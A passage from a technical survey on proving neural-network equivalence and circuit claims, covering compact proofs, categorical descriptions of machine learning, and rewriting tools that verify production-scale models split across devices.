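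The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for most of the others. Many of those had weights that don't fit the interpretation.

Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, based on cosets (equal-sized blocks into which a group divides). It gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Interventions had seemed to support the coset explanation, but they gave results in the same direction on a network for which it could not be true. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because the failure may come from an overly pessimistic step in the proof.

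*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to assess any causal explanation of a network, whichever method produced it. The proofs by Gross, Yip, Wu and their colleagues are all about one-layer networks.

### How the methods compare with rewriting

| | Diagram rewriting | Joint verification | Differential verification | Compact proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it proves | exact equality, or a bounded error if each step has a bound | outputs differ by at most δ | outputs differ by at most ε, or confident choices agree | a minimum accuracy, sometimes through the distance to an ideal network |
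| Inputs | all inputs or a chosen region | small regions around a few images | small regions or larger boxes | every input of a small, finite task |
| Certificate | the list of rewrites | the papers report only the verifier's verdict | the papers report only the verifier's verdict | a general argument and a record of the program's run |
| Readable? | each step, though there may be very many | no | no | the argument is, but the record is not |
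| Largest example | small networks built by hand | a traffic-sign classifier with about 270,000 weights | small ReLU networks for the tasks above | one-layer transformers |

Rewriting is the only one of the four methods that turns the network into the circuit step by step. Verification has the advantage of running automatically on weights from ordinary training. Of the proofs described here, only those by Gross and colleagues cover a softmax attention head whose pattern depends on the input.

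### Using a verifier inside a rewriting proof

Rewriting and verification could be combined, because a rewrite changes only a small part of a diagram and verifiers work well on small problems. The rewrite in Section 5 replaced ρ(a − 2b) − ρ(−a + 1.99b) with a − 2b, and its error bound of 0.01 was worked out by hand. A rewriting tool could use a verifier to prove that bound instead. The verifier would need to check at most four cases, since each of the two neurons is either on or off.

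Bound propagation can also supply the ranges that some rewrite rules need. For example, the grouping rule for ⊙ in Section 3 holds only for values between 0 and 1. The tool can also use ranges to find neurons that never switch. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, the input of ρ(a + b + 3) is always positive, so the tool can delete that ρ. The neuron ρ(a + b − 3) always outputs 0, so the tool can delete the whole neuron. Neither change affects the network's output on the region, and the matrix rules can then merge the remaining linear boxes.

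Rewriting can also help a verifier. Replacing ρ(t) − ρ(−t) with a wire before running the verifier removes the slack of 1.5 without any splitting. QuPRS, described in Section 2, gains speed on quantum circuits in the same way. In the proof by Wu and colleagues, rewriting could handle the change of variables in the idealised network, while numerical bounds account for the difference between that network and the trained one.

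When a verifier checks each replacement separately, say two neurons at a time, it can't account for how their errors combine with errors elsewhere, so the proof has to assume the worst case wherever replacements join. Gross and colleagues lost their guarantee this way when they simplified each matrix on its own. A combined tool would need to choose pieces large enough for errors to cancel inside them but small enough for the verifier to finish.

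## What have categorical descriptions of machine learning been used for, and at what scale?

Researchers have mostly used category theory to describe architectures and training, and in a few cases to find faster ways of computing a model. The largest model they have described appears to be DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, but the description covers its architecture, not its weights. Nearly all the theorems in this literature hold for any weights. A claim about a circuit concerns a network's particular trained weights, so these theorems can supply some steps of a proof, but usually not the step that simplifies a trained component.

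### What category theory adds to a drawing

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B can be followed by any arrow from B to C, how a chain of arrows is grouped makes no difference, and every object has an identity arrow that does nothing. For neural networks, the objects are types of data, such as lists of 512 numbers, and the arrows are functions. A layer that outputs 512 numbers cannot be followed by a layer that takes 300, and a program can catch that mistake without running the network.

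A functor is a mapping F between categories that preserves composition, so F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g). The semantics ⟦·⟧ from Section 1 is a functor, which is why a sound rule works inside any larger diagram. Counting weights is another example, since the number of weights in two consecutive layers is the sum of the numbers in each. Test accuracy is not a functor, because the accuracies of two parts do not determine the accuracy of the whole. *Functor String Diagrams* (Abbott and Zardini, 2024) draws a functor as an extra wire above the diagram, which makes F(f ; g) and F(f) ; F(g) the same picture.

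### Training as composition

In *Backprop as Functor* (2019), Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras proved that gradient descent respects composition, meaning that joining the training steps of two parts of a network gives the same result as working out the training step of the joined network. They describe each part with three functions, which compute its output, update its parameters, and send a corrected input back to the part before it.

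*Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) surveys the work that followed. Most of it uses two constructions. In the first, Para, an arrow from A to B is a set P of possible parameters together with a function P × A → B. The second is the lens, which has a forward function from input to output and a backward function that turns a gradient at the output into a gradient at the input. Joining two lenses means running the forward functions in order and then the backward functions in reverse order.

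For example, let one layer compute u = px and the next y = qu, with p = 3, q = 0.5 and x = 2.

1. Going forward, u = 6 and y = 3.
2. If the target is 5 and the error is ½(y − 5)², the gradient at y is −2.
3. The second layer's backward function gives u × (−2) = −12 for q and q × (−2) = −1 for u.
4. The first layer's backward function takes that −1 and gives x × (−1) = −2 for p.

With a learning rate of 0.01, q becomes 0.62 and p becomes 3.02, which moves the output from 3 to 3.74.

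This is the ordinary chain rule. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues extended the account in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021) to loss functions and to optimisers such as Adam. They also covered Boolean circuits, which have no ordinary derivatives because their parameters are bits. They wrote a Python implementation and used it to train small classifiers, including one for MNIST digits. The theorems describe each step of training for any values of the weights, but they do not cover the algorithm that the finished network runs.

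### Architectures as algebra

Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a single theory for both the constraints a network should satisfy and the operations that implement it. They start from equivariance, which means that transforming the input before applying a layer gives the same result as transforming the output afterwards.

Suppose a layer with the matrix [a b; c d] acts on an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Swapping the pixels before applying the layer gives (ax₂ + bx₁, cx₂ + dx₁), and swapping the outputs afterwards gives (cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂). These are equal for every input only if a = d and b = c, so a layer required to give the same result either way has two free weights instead of four. The same reasoning with shifts of a larger image leads to convolution, the standard layer for image networks.

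The theory also covers operations that nobody can undo, such as adding an item to the front of a list. If a function f satisfies

f(empty list) = r₀ and f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)),

it must apply the same r₁ at every position, as a recurrent network does. A copy box on the parameter wire expresses this weight sharing, because it sends one set of weights to several places. Gavranović and colleagues support their position with worked examples rather than trained models. They hope that the theory will lead to networks that can learn only correct logical arguments, which remains a hypothesis.

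Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, objects that this theory describes architectures without giving a procedure for building them, and tries to supply one for logic. In the abstract, Nye calls logical violations in the resulting networks "mathematically impossible", but the trainable version is only approximate. It replaces "x and y" with σ(β(x + y − 1.5)), "x or y" with σ(β(x + y − 0.5)) and "not x" with σ(β(1 − 2x)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In logic, "not (x and y)" equals "(not x) or (not y)", but at β = 10 and x = y = 1 the first is about 0.00005 and the second about 0.0067. The law becomes exact only as β grows without limit. Nye leaves practical training methods to future work.

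In *From Categorized Neural Architectures to Subexponential Proof Theory*, Ramírez Ovalle (2026) works in the opposite direction, deriving a logic from an architecture. The designer states which kinds of data the architecture may copy or discard, and these permissions determine the rules of a proof system. Ramírez Ovalle proves the system sound for the permitted diagrams, but says it is not a logic of whole transformers.

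### Drawing models that people use

Much of this work had covered only simple networks. In *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, Abbott (2024) attributes this to the notation. Tensor networks (Section 4) use wires to show the axes of each array, but copying is hard to draw in them. Diagrams whose wires carry data can show copying but hide the axes. Abbott's diagrams show both by drawing a wire for each axis and a dashed line between separate arrays. The examples include the transformer and two well-known image models.

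The result of an operation on a table can depend on which axis it acts on. Applying softmax to the rows of [2 0; 0 0] gives [0.88 0.12; 0.5 0.5], while applying it to the columns gives [0.88 0.5; 0.12 0.5]. Both functions take a 2 × 2 table to a 2 × 2 table, so their type does not distinguish them, but a rewrite that is sound for one may be unsound for the other. In *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, Abbott and Zardini (2026) define a category in which every operation records which axes it acts on and which it repeats over. They use this framework to describe DeepSeek-V3, and their software, written in Python and TypeScript, draws such descriptions and compiles them to PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library.

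### Deriving FlashAttention

*FlashAttention on a Napkin* (Abbott and Zardini, 2024) uses diagrams to rederive FlashAttention, an algorithm that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. FlashAttention computes the same output as a standard attention head without ever storing the whole table of attention scores. For a text of 8,192 tokens, that table has 67 million scores, and writing it to a GPU's main memory and reading it back takes longer than much of the arithmetic.

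The derivation depends on a property they call streamability: a function can process its input in batches if it can combine each new batch with a stored result. Softmax followed by a weighted sum has this property. With scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, the output is

(Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ) / (Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)),

so it is enough to keep two running totals, one for the top and one for the bottom, and divide at the end. The rest goes as follows.

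1. Put the multiplication of queries and keys, which produces the scores, in front of the softmax. A theorem says that the combination is still streamable.
2. Repeat the whole computation for every query and every entry of the value vectors. This also preserves streamability.
3. Label the key axis with a batch size, so that only one batch is in fast memory at a time.
4. Label the query axis with a group size, so that different processors handle different queries.

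The labels can also be used to calculate how much data the processors transfer. For q queries, x keys, vectors of length d and fast memory that holds M numbers, they transfer about 2qd + 4qxd²/M numbers. Halving the bytes per number can therefore make attention up to four times as fast, because each number takes half as long to move and twice as many fit in fast memory.

Abbott and Zardini compared their model with published speeds for FlashAttention-3, which reached 75% of the hardware's maximum with 16-bit numbers and 60% with 8-bit numbers. The model matches both figures if the softmax step takes 66% longer than its ideal time. They chose that percentage after seeing the speeds and offer it as a hypothesis to test. Their own algorithm needs more memory than FlashAttention-3 because their diagrams cannot yet represent one of FlashAttention-3's techniques for handling data inside the processor.

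### Rewriting one kind of attention into another

*On the Anatomy of Attention* (Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) uses rewriting to relate variants of attention. One derivation leads to linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of that length.

Let qᵢ, kⱼ and vⱼ be the query, key and value vectors at positions i and j. Attention with a general similarity function computes

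zᵢ = Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ).

Choosing the exponential of a scaled dot product for sim gives standard attention. For linear attention, choose sim(q, k) = φ(q) · φ(k), where φ turns a vector into another vector of fixed length. Every step after this choice is exact:

1. The diagram applies φ inside a box that it repeats for every pair of positions. Move φ out of the box, so that it acts once on each query and once on each key.
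2. The repeated dot products now form a matrix product. With the vectors φ(qᵢ) as the rows of Q and φ(kⱼ) as the rows of K, the table of similarities is QKᵀ.
3. Each row of this table is divided by its sum and then multiplied by V, the matrix of values. By associativity, multiply by V first and divide afterwards.
4. A copy box sends QKᵀ to two places, since both the top and the bottom of the fraction need it. Slide the multiplication through the copy box, so that the diagram computes QKᵀ twice.
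5. Use associativity on each copy. The top (QKᵀ)V becomes Q(KᵀV), and the bottom (QKᵀ)1 becomes Q(Kᵀ1), where 1 is a column of ones.

Suppose φ(q) = (1, 2) for one query, the three keys give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the values are 6, 12 and 3. The original diagram computes similarities of 1, 2 and 3, so its output is (6 + 24 + 9)/6 = 6.5. In the new diagram, KᵀV = (9, 15) and Kᵀ1 = (2, 2), so the output is also (9 + 30)/(2 + 4) = 6.5.

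The saving comes from never building QKᵀ. If φ(k) and the values each have 128 entries, KᵀV has 16,384 entries however long the text is. Step 4 increases the computation in the diagram before step 5 reduces it. A simplifier that never applies steps that increase computation, such as PyZX, would miss this derivation.

The proof does not show that linear attention equals standard attention. No φ of finite length reproduces the exponential exactly for all vectors, so replacing the exponential with such a φ changes the function.

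Many other rewrites by Khatri and colleagues also change the function. They treat each trainable box as a universal approximator, which could learn any function, and so allow a more specific diagram to replace it. For instance, a general box may become an addition, which turns a connection around another box into a residual connection. This is a reasonable way to trace how one design developed into another, but it cannot prove a claim about a circuit, because a trained box computes one particular function, and replacing it with an addition is sound only if that function is addition.

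Khatri and colleagues also used their system for an experiment in which they listed all the attention mechanisms that they could build from up to five standard pieces. They removed those that were chains of simpler ones or that rewriting showed to be needlessly complicated. They then trained language models with the remaining 14 on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The models had one to five layers and vectors of length 512. The gap between the best and worst mechanisms was smaller than the variation from tuning a single one, so they conclude that the structure of attention does not seem to matter much for this task. However, the models read only 35 tokens at a time, so the result is weak evidence about large models that have to find information in long texts.

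### Models and software built from diagrams

Bob Coecke proposed DisCoCirc, a model of text that starts from a diagram instead of having one drawn afterwards. Each character in a story has a wire, and each verb is a box on the wires of the characters involved. In "Alice walks north. Bob follows Alice", the first sentence puts a box on Alice's wire, and the second puts a box across both wires. Training determines what each box does. In 2024 researchers at the company Quantinuum tested a quantum version on simple stories about people moving around. They trained the boxes on an ordinary computer using short stories, then ran longer stories on a 20-qubit quantum computer.

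These models are tiny, but they make equations about trained parts easy to state. If a box means "turns around", two of them in a row should equal a bare wire, and a researcher can test whether the learned box satisfies this equation. A transformer has no ready-made box for "turns around", so the researcher would first have to find the part that performs this operation.

Other researchers have used string diagrams to build compilers. Paul Wilson and Fabio Zanasi store a diagram as arrays of integers and give fast parallel algorithms for joining diagrams and for applying a functor to every box. To differentiate a model, they apply a functor that replaces each box with its lens. The resulting diagram computes the gradient of the whole model. The compiler catgrad uses this approach to produce training code that runs without a deep-learning library.

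### Any weights or these weights

An architecture with parameters p and input x has output f(p, x). The exact rewrites of attention prove that f(p, x) = f′(p, x) for every p and every x, where f′ is the output of the rewritten architecture. A circuit claim states that f(p, x) = g(x) for some simpler g, but only for the p that training produced. Para can express both statements, since one can feed that p into the parameter wire as a constant, but a proof of the circuit claim has to use the numbers in p.

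Two layers that multiply by w₁ and then by w₂ are equal to one layer that multiplies by w₁w₂, whatever the weights are. The two layers are equal to a bare wire only if w₁w₂ = 1, for example if the weights are 4 and 0.25. The ZX-calculus is useful largely because it handles equations that hold only for particular values, such as the cancellation of eight T gates in Section 2.

| Work | Main result | Weights | Largest application |
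| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras | training steps compose | any | theory only |
| Cruttwell and colleagues | losses and optimisers compose too | any | MNIST classifier |
| Gavranović and colleagues | constraints determine weight sharing | any that satisfy the constraint | worked examples |
| Abbott and Zardini, on FlashAttention | batched attention equals ordinary attention | any | attention on one modern GPU |
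| Abbott and Zardini, on repeated axes | a precise language for architectures | any | DeepSeek-V3's architecture |
| Khatri and colleagues | linear attention equals its fast form | any | language models with five layers |
| DisCoCirc | models with a box for each word | trained | short stories on 20 qubits |

A result that holds for any weights also holds for trained ones, so a circuit proof can use it. The path expansion in Section 4 is one example. Symmetry can also help, as in the proof by Wu and colleagues in Section 6, but ordinary training may only bring the weights close to a symmetric pattern. If a is 1.00 and d is 0.99 in the two-pixel layer, the swap law does not hold, and the proof needs the error bounds of Section 5.

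In *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, Abbott and Zardini set trained behaviour aside, writing that the "black-box" behaviour of networks "can be separated from the study of architectures in isolation". That is sensible for engineering, but interpretability researchers want to explain the black-box behaviour.

### Does the formalism only rename known facts?

The main examples came before their categorical descriptions. Backpropagation was decades old when Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras described it as a functor. Engineers developed FlashAttention two years before diagrams of it appeared, and Katharopoulos and colleagues published linear attention in 2020. Abbott and Zardini, who work in the field, write in *Functor String Diagrams* that categorical work on machine learning often studies toy models, and Abbott also criticises its reliance on plain stacks of linear layers and activation functions.

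A general method can be worth having even if its first results were already known. FlashAttention took three versions over three years to make full use of newer hardware, whereas the diagrams give a procedure that others can repeat. Abbott and Zardini report that this procedure has since produced algorithms for further variants of attention. The lens account has extended gradient-based learning to Boolean circuits, where the usual calculus does not apply. A precise notation for the components let Khatri and colleagues list their 14 mechanisms systematically.

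Most theorems in categorical machine learning seem to redescribe known facts, as sceptics argue. The case for the approach is strongest where a diagram leads to something measurable, such as a faster program. In quantum computing, the ZX-calculus also began by redescribing known facts, but it later produced circuits with fewer T gates than any earlier method had found. Categorical machine learning does not yet appear to have comparable benchmark results.

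The software is probably the most useful product so far for circuit claims, because a proof by rewriting has to start from an exact diagram of the model, with every axis in the right place. But Abbott and Zardini note that code implementations of their framework rarely include equations between different ways of building the same term. A prover would have to apply such equations thousands of times, and would also need the trained weights.

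## Can rewriting prove equivalence for models of production size?

Rewriting can prove equivalence for models of production size when both sides implement the same model. In 2025 a rewriting tool proved that Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, computes the same function after engineers split it across 32 processor cores. The proof took less than three minutes on an ordinary six-core processor. The tool is fast because it never reads the trained weights, but for the same reason the method does not carry over directly to circuit claims.

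### The engineering problem

At two bytes each, 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB, about ten times the memory of an 80 GB GPU. Engineers therefore split the model's arrays across many devices and add steps that exchange and combine partial results. Mistakes in these steps often go unnoticed because the program still runs and only the quality of the model suffers. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, searched the records of three training systems for such bugs and found 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. One of them, a wrongly scaled training loss, took developers and users months of discussion to identify.

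Moving a model to another framework carries the same risk. Hugging Face's Transformers library provides reference versions of many language models. The vLLM library runs the same models faster, but it uses different operations and arranges the weights differently.

Testing is of limited help because two correct versions round differently and so give slightly different outputs. A small difference may or may not be a bug. For the largest models, there is also no single-device run to compare with.

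A proof compares the two computation graphs instead. A computation graph is close to a string diagram in which one box may stand for a whole matrix product or softmax. The diagrams for ReLU networks in Section 1 were more detailed, with a separate box for every weight.

### A split matrix product in an e-graph

Suppose a model multiplies X by W. To share the work between two devices, engineers cut X into a left half X₁ and a right half X₂, and W into a top half W₁ and a bottom half W₂. One device computes X₁W₁, the other computes X₂W₂, and a final step adds the results. For example, let X be the row [1 2 3 4] and W the column [5; 6; 7; 8]. The first device gets 5 + 12 = 17, the second gets 21 + 32 = 53, and the sum is 70, the same as the full product. The general rule is

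[X₁ X₂] · [W₁; W₂] = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂.

An e-graph groups expressions into classes whose members are all equal. Each operation takes classes as inputs rather than single expressions, so XW stands for every product of an expression in X's class with one in W's class.

1. Put both graphs into the e-graph. The original contributes X, W and XW. The split version contributes X₁, X₂, W₁, W₂, X₁W₁, X₂W₂ and the sum X₁W₁ + X₂W₂. At this point each of the ten expressions has a class to itself.
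2. Record how the engineers cut the inputs, by adding [X₁ X₂] to X's class and [W₁; W₂] to W's class.
3. Search for the left side of the rule. XW matches, because X's class contains [X₁ X₂] and W's class contains [W₁; W₂].
4. Add the right side, X₁W₁ + X₂W₂, to the class of XW. The e-graph already contains this expression as the output of the split version, so the two classes merge.

Both outputs are now in the same class, which proves them equal for every X and W. If the engineers had forgotten the final addition, the first device would output X₁W₁, and no sound rule could put that in the class of XW.

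Suppose both versions next apply GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The e-graph then contains GELU of XW and GELU of X₁W₁ + X₂W₂. Both terms apply the same operation to the same class, so they merge without any rule about GELU. This step is called congruence, and it works the same way for other functions that no rule covers.

Equality saturation applies every rule wherever it matches until nothing new appears or memory runs out. The e-graph keeps every old expression, so nobody has to choose an order for the rules, and a rule that makes an expression longer doesn't lose the shorter one. The derivation of linear attention in Section 7 would therefore cause no difficulty, even though it has to duplicate a computation before it can save any. However, the e-graph can grow very large.

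### Splitting a model across devices

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Scalify, the tool that checked the 405-billion-parameter model. Scalify ran out of resources when given the whole graph of an 8-billion-parameter model at once. It therefore cuts both graphs at layer boundaries, proves each pair of layers equal, and reuses the result for later pairs with the same structure.

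Inside a layer, Scalify combines the e-graph with facts about how arrays correspond. An array is "sharded" if each device holds a slice of it, and "partial" if the devices hold arrays that add up to it. Under one rule, XW is partial if X and W are both sharded along the dimension that the product sums over. Under another, adding up a partial array across devices restores the original. These two rules replace the four steps above, for any number of devices. Scalify has 25 general rules of this sort, and supporting another way of splitting models took two more rules and 30 lines of code.

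Many bugs put the right numbers in the wrong places. The table [1 2 3; 4 5 6] has two rows and three columns. Transposing it gives [1 4; 2 5; 3 6], while reshaping it to three rows gives [1 2; 3 4; 5 6]. Both results have the same shape, so checking shapes can't reveal that one was used instead of the other. An error of this type in Amazon's Transformers NeuronX scrambled the output of attention. Scalify catches such errors by giving each axis a symbol and tracking how axes are merged, split and reordered.

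Zulkifli and colleagues recreated 19 known bugs from several systems, and Scalify detected 17 of them, each in under a minute. The other two arose outside the computation graph. Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's software. When a proof fails, the tool points to operations it couldn't match even though it matched all their inputs, and this often leads straight to the faulty line. A failed proof doesn't always mean a bug, because the rules are incomplete. The tests covered only graphs for running a model, not for training it.

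Lu and colleagues' tool, TrainVerify, checks a full training step, including the gradients, for plans that use up to 8,192 GPUs. It uses an SMT solver instead of an e-graph. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. TrainVerify uses it to search for an input on which the two graphs differ, and if none exists, the graphs are equivalent.

Solvers cannot handle arrays with millions of entries, so TrainVerify shrinks every array to a few entries per dimension. Lu and colleagues prove that equality at the small size implies equality at full size, provided each operation treats all entries the same way. Without this condition, the implication can fail. For example, adding the first two entries of a list gives the same result as adding all of them if the list has two entries, but not if it has three.

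TrainVerify found all 14 known bugs that the team recreated. It also revealed that an example supplied with nnScaler could split a text across devices without splitting the word-position information, so every piece was treated as the beginning of a text. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on the 405-billion-parameter model, but Lu and colleagues report 8.0 hours. Either way, the two tools' times are only loosely comparable because the tools check different graphs on different machines.

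Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two to Entangle*, ask the slightly different question of whether one can recover the original model's outputs from the split model's outputs. Their tool, Entangle, allows only rearranging and adding in the recovery. Without this limit, a split model that returned its inputs unchanged would pass, since one could compute the original outputs from them. Entangle goes through the original graph one operation at a time and uses rewriting to express each result in terms of arrays in the split version. The final expressions serve as a certificate that the original outputs can be recovered.

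Bugs at ByteDance prompted this work. In one, engineers had split the input X into top and bottom halves, X₁ and X₂, but left the weights A split into A₁ and A₂. The devices computed X₁A₁ and X₂A₂ but not X₁A₂ or X₂A₁, and all the shapes were still as expected. Entangle assumes that both versions perform their operations in the same order, so it may report a bug in a correct model that breaks this assumption, though Wang and colleagues had not encountered such a case.

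### Finding rules during the check

Rules about splitting help little when two frameworks use different operations. Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, therefore built Emerge, which looks for the rules it needs while comparing a model in Transformers with the same model in vLLM.

In GPT-2, for example, Transformers computes a layer with an operation called addmm, and vLLM uses one called linear, with the weights stored in transposed form. Emerge relates them in these steps:

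1. Run both versions on the same input and save every intermediate array.
2. Compare the stored weights, which shows that one table is the transpose of the other.
3. Look for arrays that have nearly the same values but are not yet in the same class. The outputs of addmm and linear are such a pair.
4. Trace both outputs back to inputs they share, and replace those inputs with variables. This gives the candidate rule linear(a, cᵀ, b) = addmm(b, a, c).
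5. Test or prove the rule. If it passes, merge the two classes and reuse the rule in later layers.

Some rules hold only under certain conditions. For example, cutting an array into pieces of length 512 is the same as cutting it into three equal pieces only if the array's length is 1,536. Emerge records this condition with the rule.

For five models, Emerge produced 86 rules, or 54 after removing duplicates. An SMT solver proved 64 of the 86. The other 22, many of them about attention, passed random tests but were not proved, because they involve fused GPU code whose formulas are not available to the solver. Even the addmm rule was only tested randomly. Zhan and colleagues found no case in which a tested rule led to a wrong result, but the equivalences they report depend partly on tests rather than proofs.

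Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones. In one of the new bugs, both libraries silently ignored a GPT-2 setting for scaling attention scores when they used faster attention code. The method covers only the parts of a program that its sample inputs reach, so it can miss a branch that handles very long texts.

| Tool | What it compares | Fastest result | Slowest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
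| Scalify (Zulkifli and colleagues) | one device with 32 cores | Llama-3.1-8B, 48 s | Mixtral-8x22B, 3 min 1 s |
| TrainVerify (Lu and colleagues) | one device with up to 8,192 GPUs, for a training step | Llama3-8B, 0.2 h | DeepSeek-V3-671B, 9.0 h |
| Entangle (Wang and colleagues) | an original with its split version | 10 s | 245 s |
| Emerge (Zhan and colleagues) | Transformers with vLLM | GPT-2, 11 s | Mistral 12B, 350 s |

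### Proving the rules

A single unsound rewrite rule can let a wrong program pass, and people write most of these rules by hand. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) checks rules automatically. XLA, a widely used compiler for machine learning, simplifies computation graphs with 175 rules. *TensorRight* proved 115 of them correct for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions, 108 of them in under a second each.

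Checking a rule on small examples is not enough. In one example, the left side of the rule keeps the first half of an array along every dimension, and the right side keeps every second entry instead. Both sides then set to zero every entry that is past the first position in all dimensions. For the list (5, 6, 7, 8), the left side gives (5, 6) and then (5, 0), and the right side gives (5, 7) and then (5, 0). The two sides agree for every list. But in a table, the entries in the top row and left column survive the last step, and the two sides keep different ones, so the rule is false for two dimensions.

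TensorRight covers all sizes by treating them as unknown whole numbers in an SMT solver. To cover any number of dimensions, it calculates a limit k for each rule. Arora and colleagues prove that any counterexample with more than k dimensions can be reduced to one with k, so checking up to k dimensions is enough. For 110 of the 115 rules, this took a single check.

The tool also proved a more general version of one XLA rule about padding an image before a convolution. The compiler's programmers had restricted the original rule, writing in a comment that they "cowardly refuse to think about" the general case.

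TensorRight cannot express the 29 rules that involve operations like reshape. This gap is important because faulty reshapes caused two of the five new bugs that Scalify found.

### Why these proofs scale

The size of the proof depends on the number of operations, not the number of weights. The rule for the split product holds for every W, so a checker can treat W as a symbol, whatever its size. Lu and colleagues varied the width of a model's layers from 1,024 to 16,384, and the checking time hardly changed. Only Emerge reads the stored weights, which it uses to match each table in one framework to its counterpart in the other.

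Large models are also repetitive. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers with nearly the same structure, so a checker can reuse most of what it proves about one layer when checking the others.

The rules are simple. Most describe how an operation interacts with cutting an array into pieces, and they rely only on linearity or on a function acting on each entry separately. For example, applying GELU to two pieces and then joining the results gives the same array as joining the pieces first and then applying GELU. The same holds for ReLU. No rule depends on where ReLU bends, so rewriting avoids the exponential number of cases that those bends caused in Section 3.

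Finally, engineers derived one graph from the other, so nearly every array in the original has a counterpart in the new version. This lets a checker divide one long proof into many short ones. The ZX benchmarks in Section 2 had the same advantage.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

The rule for the split product holds for real numbers, but computers round their results. Suppose a single device adds the products 1, 10⁸ and −10⁸ in that order, in 32-bit arithmetic. The numbers it can store near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 1 + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, and the result is 0. If the first product is on one device and the other two are on another, the devices get 1 and 0, and the sum is 1, which is correct. The two programs give different outputs even though the rule proves them equal.

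Ignoring rounding is mostly an advantage for finding bugs, because harmless rounding differences cause no false alarms. Lu and colleagues put rounding outside TrainVerify's scope for this reason. Scalify can detect that one version uses a less precise number format than the other, but it does not calculate how much this changes the output. A guarantee about the actual outputs would need error bounds like those in Section 5.

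Rounding seems a minor problem for claims that a circuit matches part of a model, because a circuit that recovers 87% of the model's performance has a far larger error than rounding could cause.

### Why a circuit claim is harder

A circuit claim depends on the numbers in W. The two-neuron rule applies only if certain weights are in the ratio −1, so the e-graph would have to contain the weights. One layer of ordinary neurons in the smallest GPT-2 has about 4.7 million weights. If each weight had its own multiplication, that layer would add millions of expressions to the e-graph before any rewriting. Scalify ran out of resources even on a graph in which each matrix product is one operation.

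Summing a neuron's inputs is also a problem. An e-graph needs rules for reordering and regrouping additions to rearrange sums freely, but saturating with these rules creates a class for every nonempty subset of the terms. Ten terms give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 classes, and the 768 inputs of a GPT-2 neuron would give about 10²³¹. Scalify avoids this where it can by recording which terms a long sum contains instead of how the program adds them.

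A circuit may also omit most of a network's attention heads, whereas a split model performs all of the original model's computation. Given a network and a circuit, Entangle would probably stop at the first missing head and report a bug. Removing a head soundly would require proving from the weights that it contributes nothing, or bounding its contribution.

Most circuits match only approximately, and e-graphs have no way to record a tolerance. A program that merged nearly equal expressions would have to store an error bound with every merge to avoid the problem shown by the chain from 0 to 1 in Section 5.

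E-graphs could still help with small, exact steps. In the four-neuron network in Section 1, the two-neuron rule did not match until someone rewrote −a + 2b as −1 times (a − 2b). An e-graph would hold both forms in one class and find the match automatically. Emerge's method also suggests comparing activations on sample inputs and, where they agree, using a solver to try to prove that they are equal.

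A more immediate use of rewriting is to transfer circuit claims from one implementation of a model to another. Interpretability researchers often study a model in a research library, while its users run it in a faster framework. If a checker proves the two versions equal, a claim about the outputs of one also holds for the other, apart from rounding.

### E-graphs for string diagrams

Ordinary e-graphs store formulas, and they store g(x) only once even if it occurs twice. This builds in the law that a box can slide through a copy box, which fails for random processes (Section 1) and quantum circuits (Section 2). An ordinary e-graph therefore can't store ZX-diagrams by treating their boxes as functions.

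In 2024 Dan Ghica, Chris Barrett and Aleksei Tiurin extended e-graphs to string diagrams in general. They started from the hypergraphs that Bonchi and colleagues use for diagram rewriting, and in effect added a kind of box that contains several equal diagrams, any of which can replace the box. They proved this representation sound and complete. It keeps the main benefit of hypergraphs, which is that no rules are needed to prove that two formulas for the same drawing are equal.

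This combines equality saturation with the graphical calculi of the earlier sections, at least in theory. The gain is smaller for ReLU networks than for quantum circuits, because networks compute functions, and ordinary e-graphs already handle copying correctly for functions. The new representation would remove the need to rearrange brackets between boxes, but it would still need rules for reordering and regrouping additions, and those rules cause most of the e-graph's growth in a layer of neurons.

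## How hard are the proofs to find, and who checks them?

Finding a proof that two networks are equal can be extremely hard, and for some pairs even the shortest proof is probably too long to write down. Checking a proof is much easier, and a small program can do it. So it doesn't matter who or what found the proof, as long as the program is correct and somebody has read the claim it checked.

### Search, length and checking

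Suppose a proof by rewriting takes 50 steps, and 100 rewrites are possible at each step. A blind search may have to try 100^50 = 10^100 chains of rewrites. A checker that receives the right chain only has to confirm 50 rewrites.

The completeness theorems for the ZX-calculus and for ReLU networks guarantee that every true equation can be proved by a chain of rewrites, but they don't limit the chain's length, so even the shortest proof could be too long to use.

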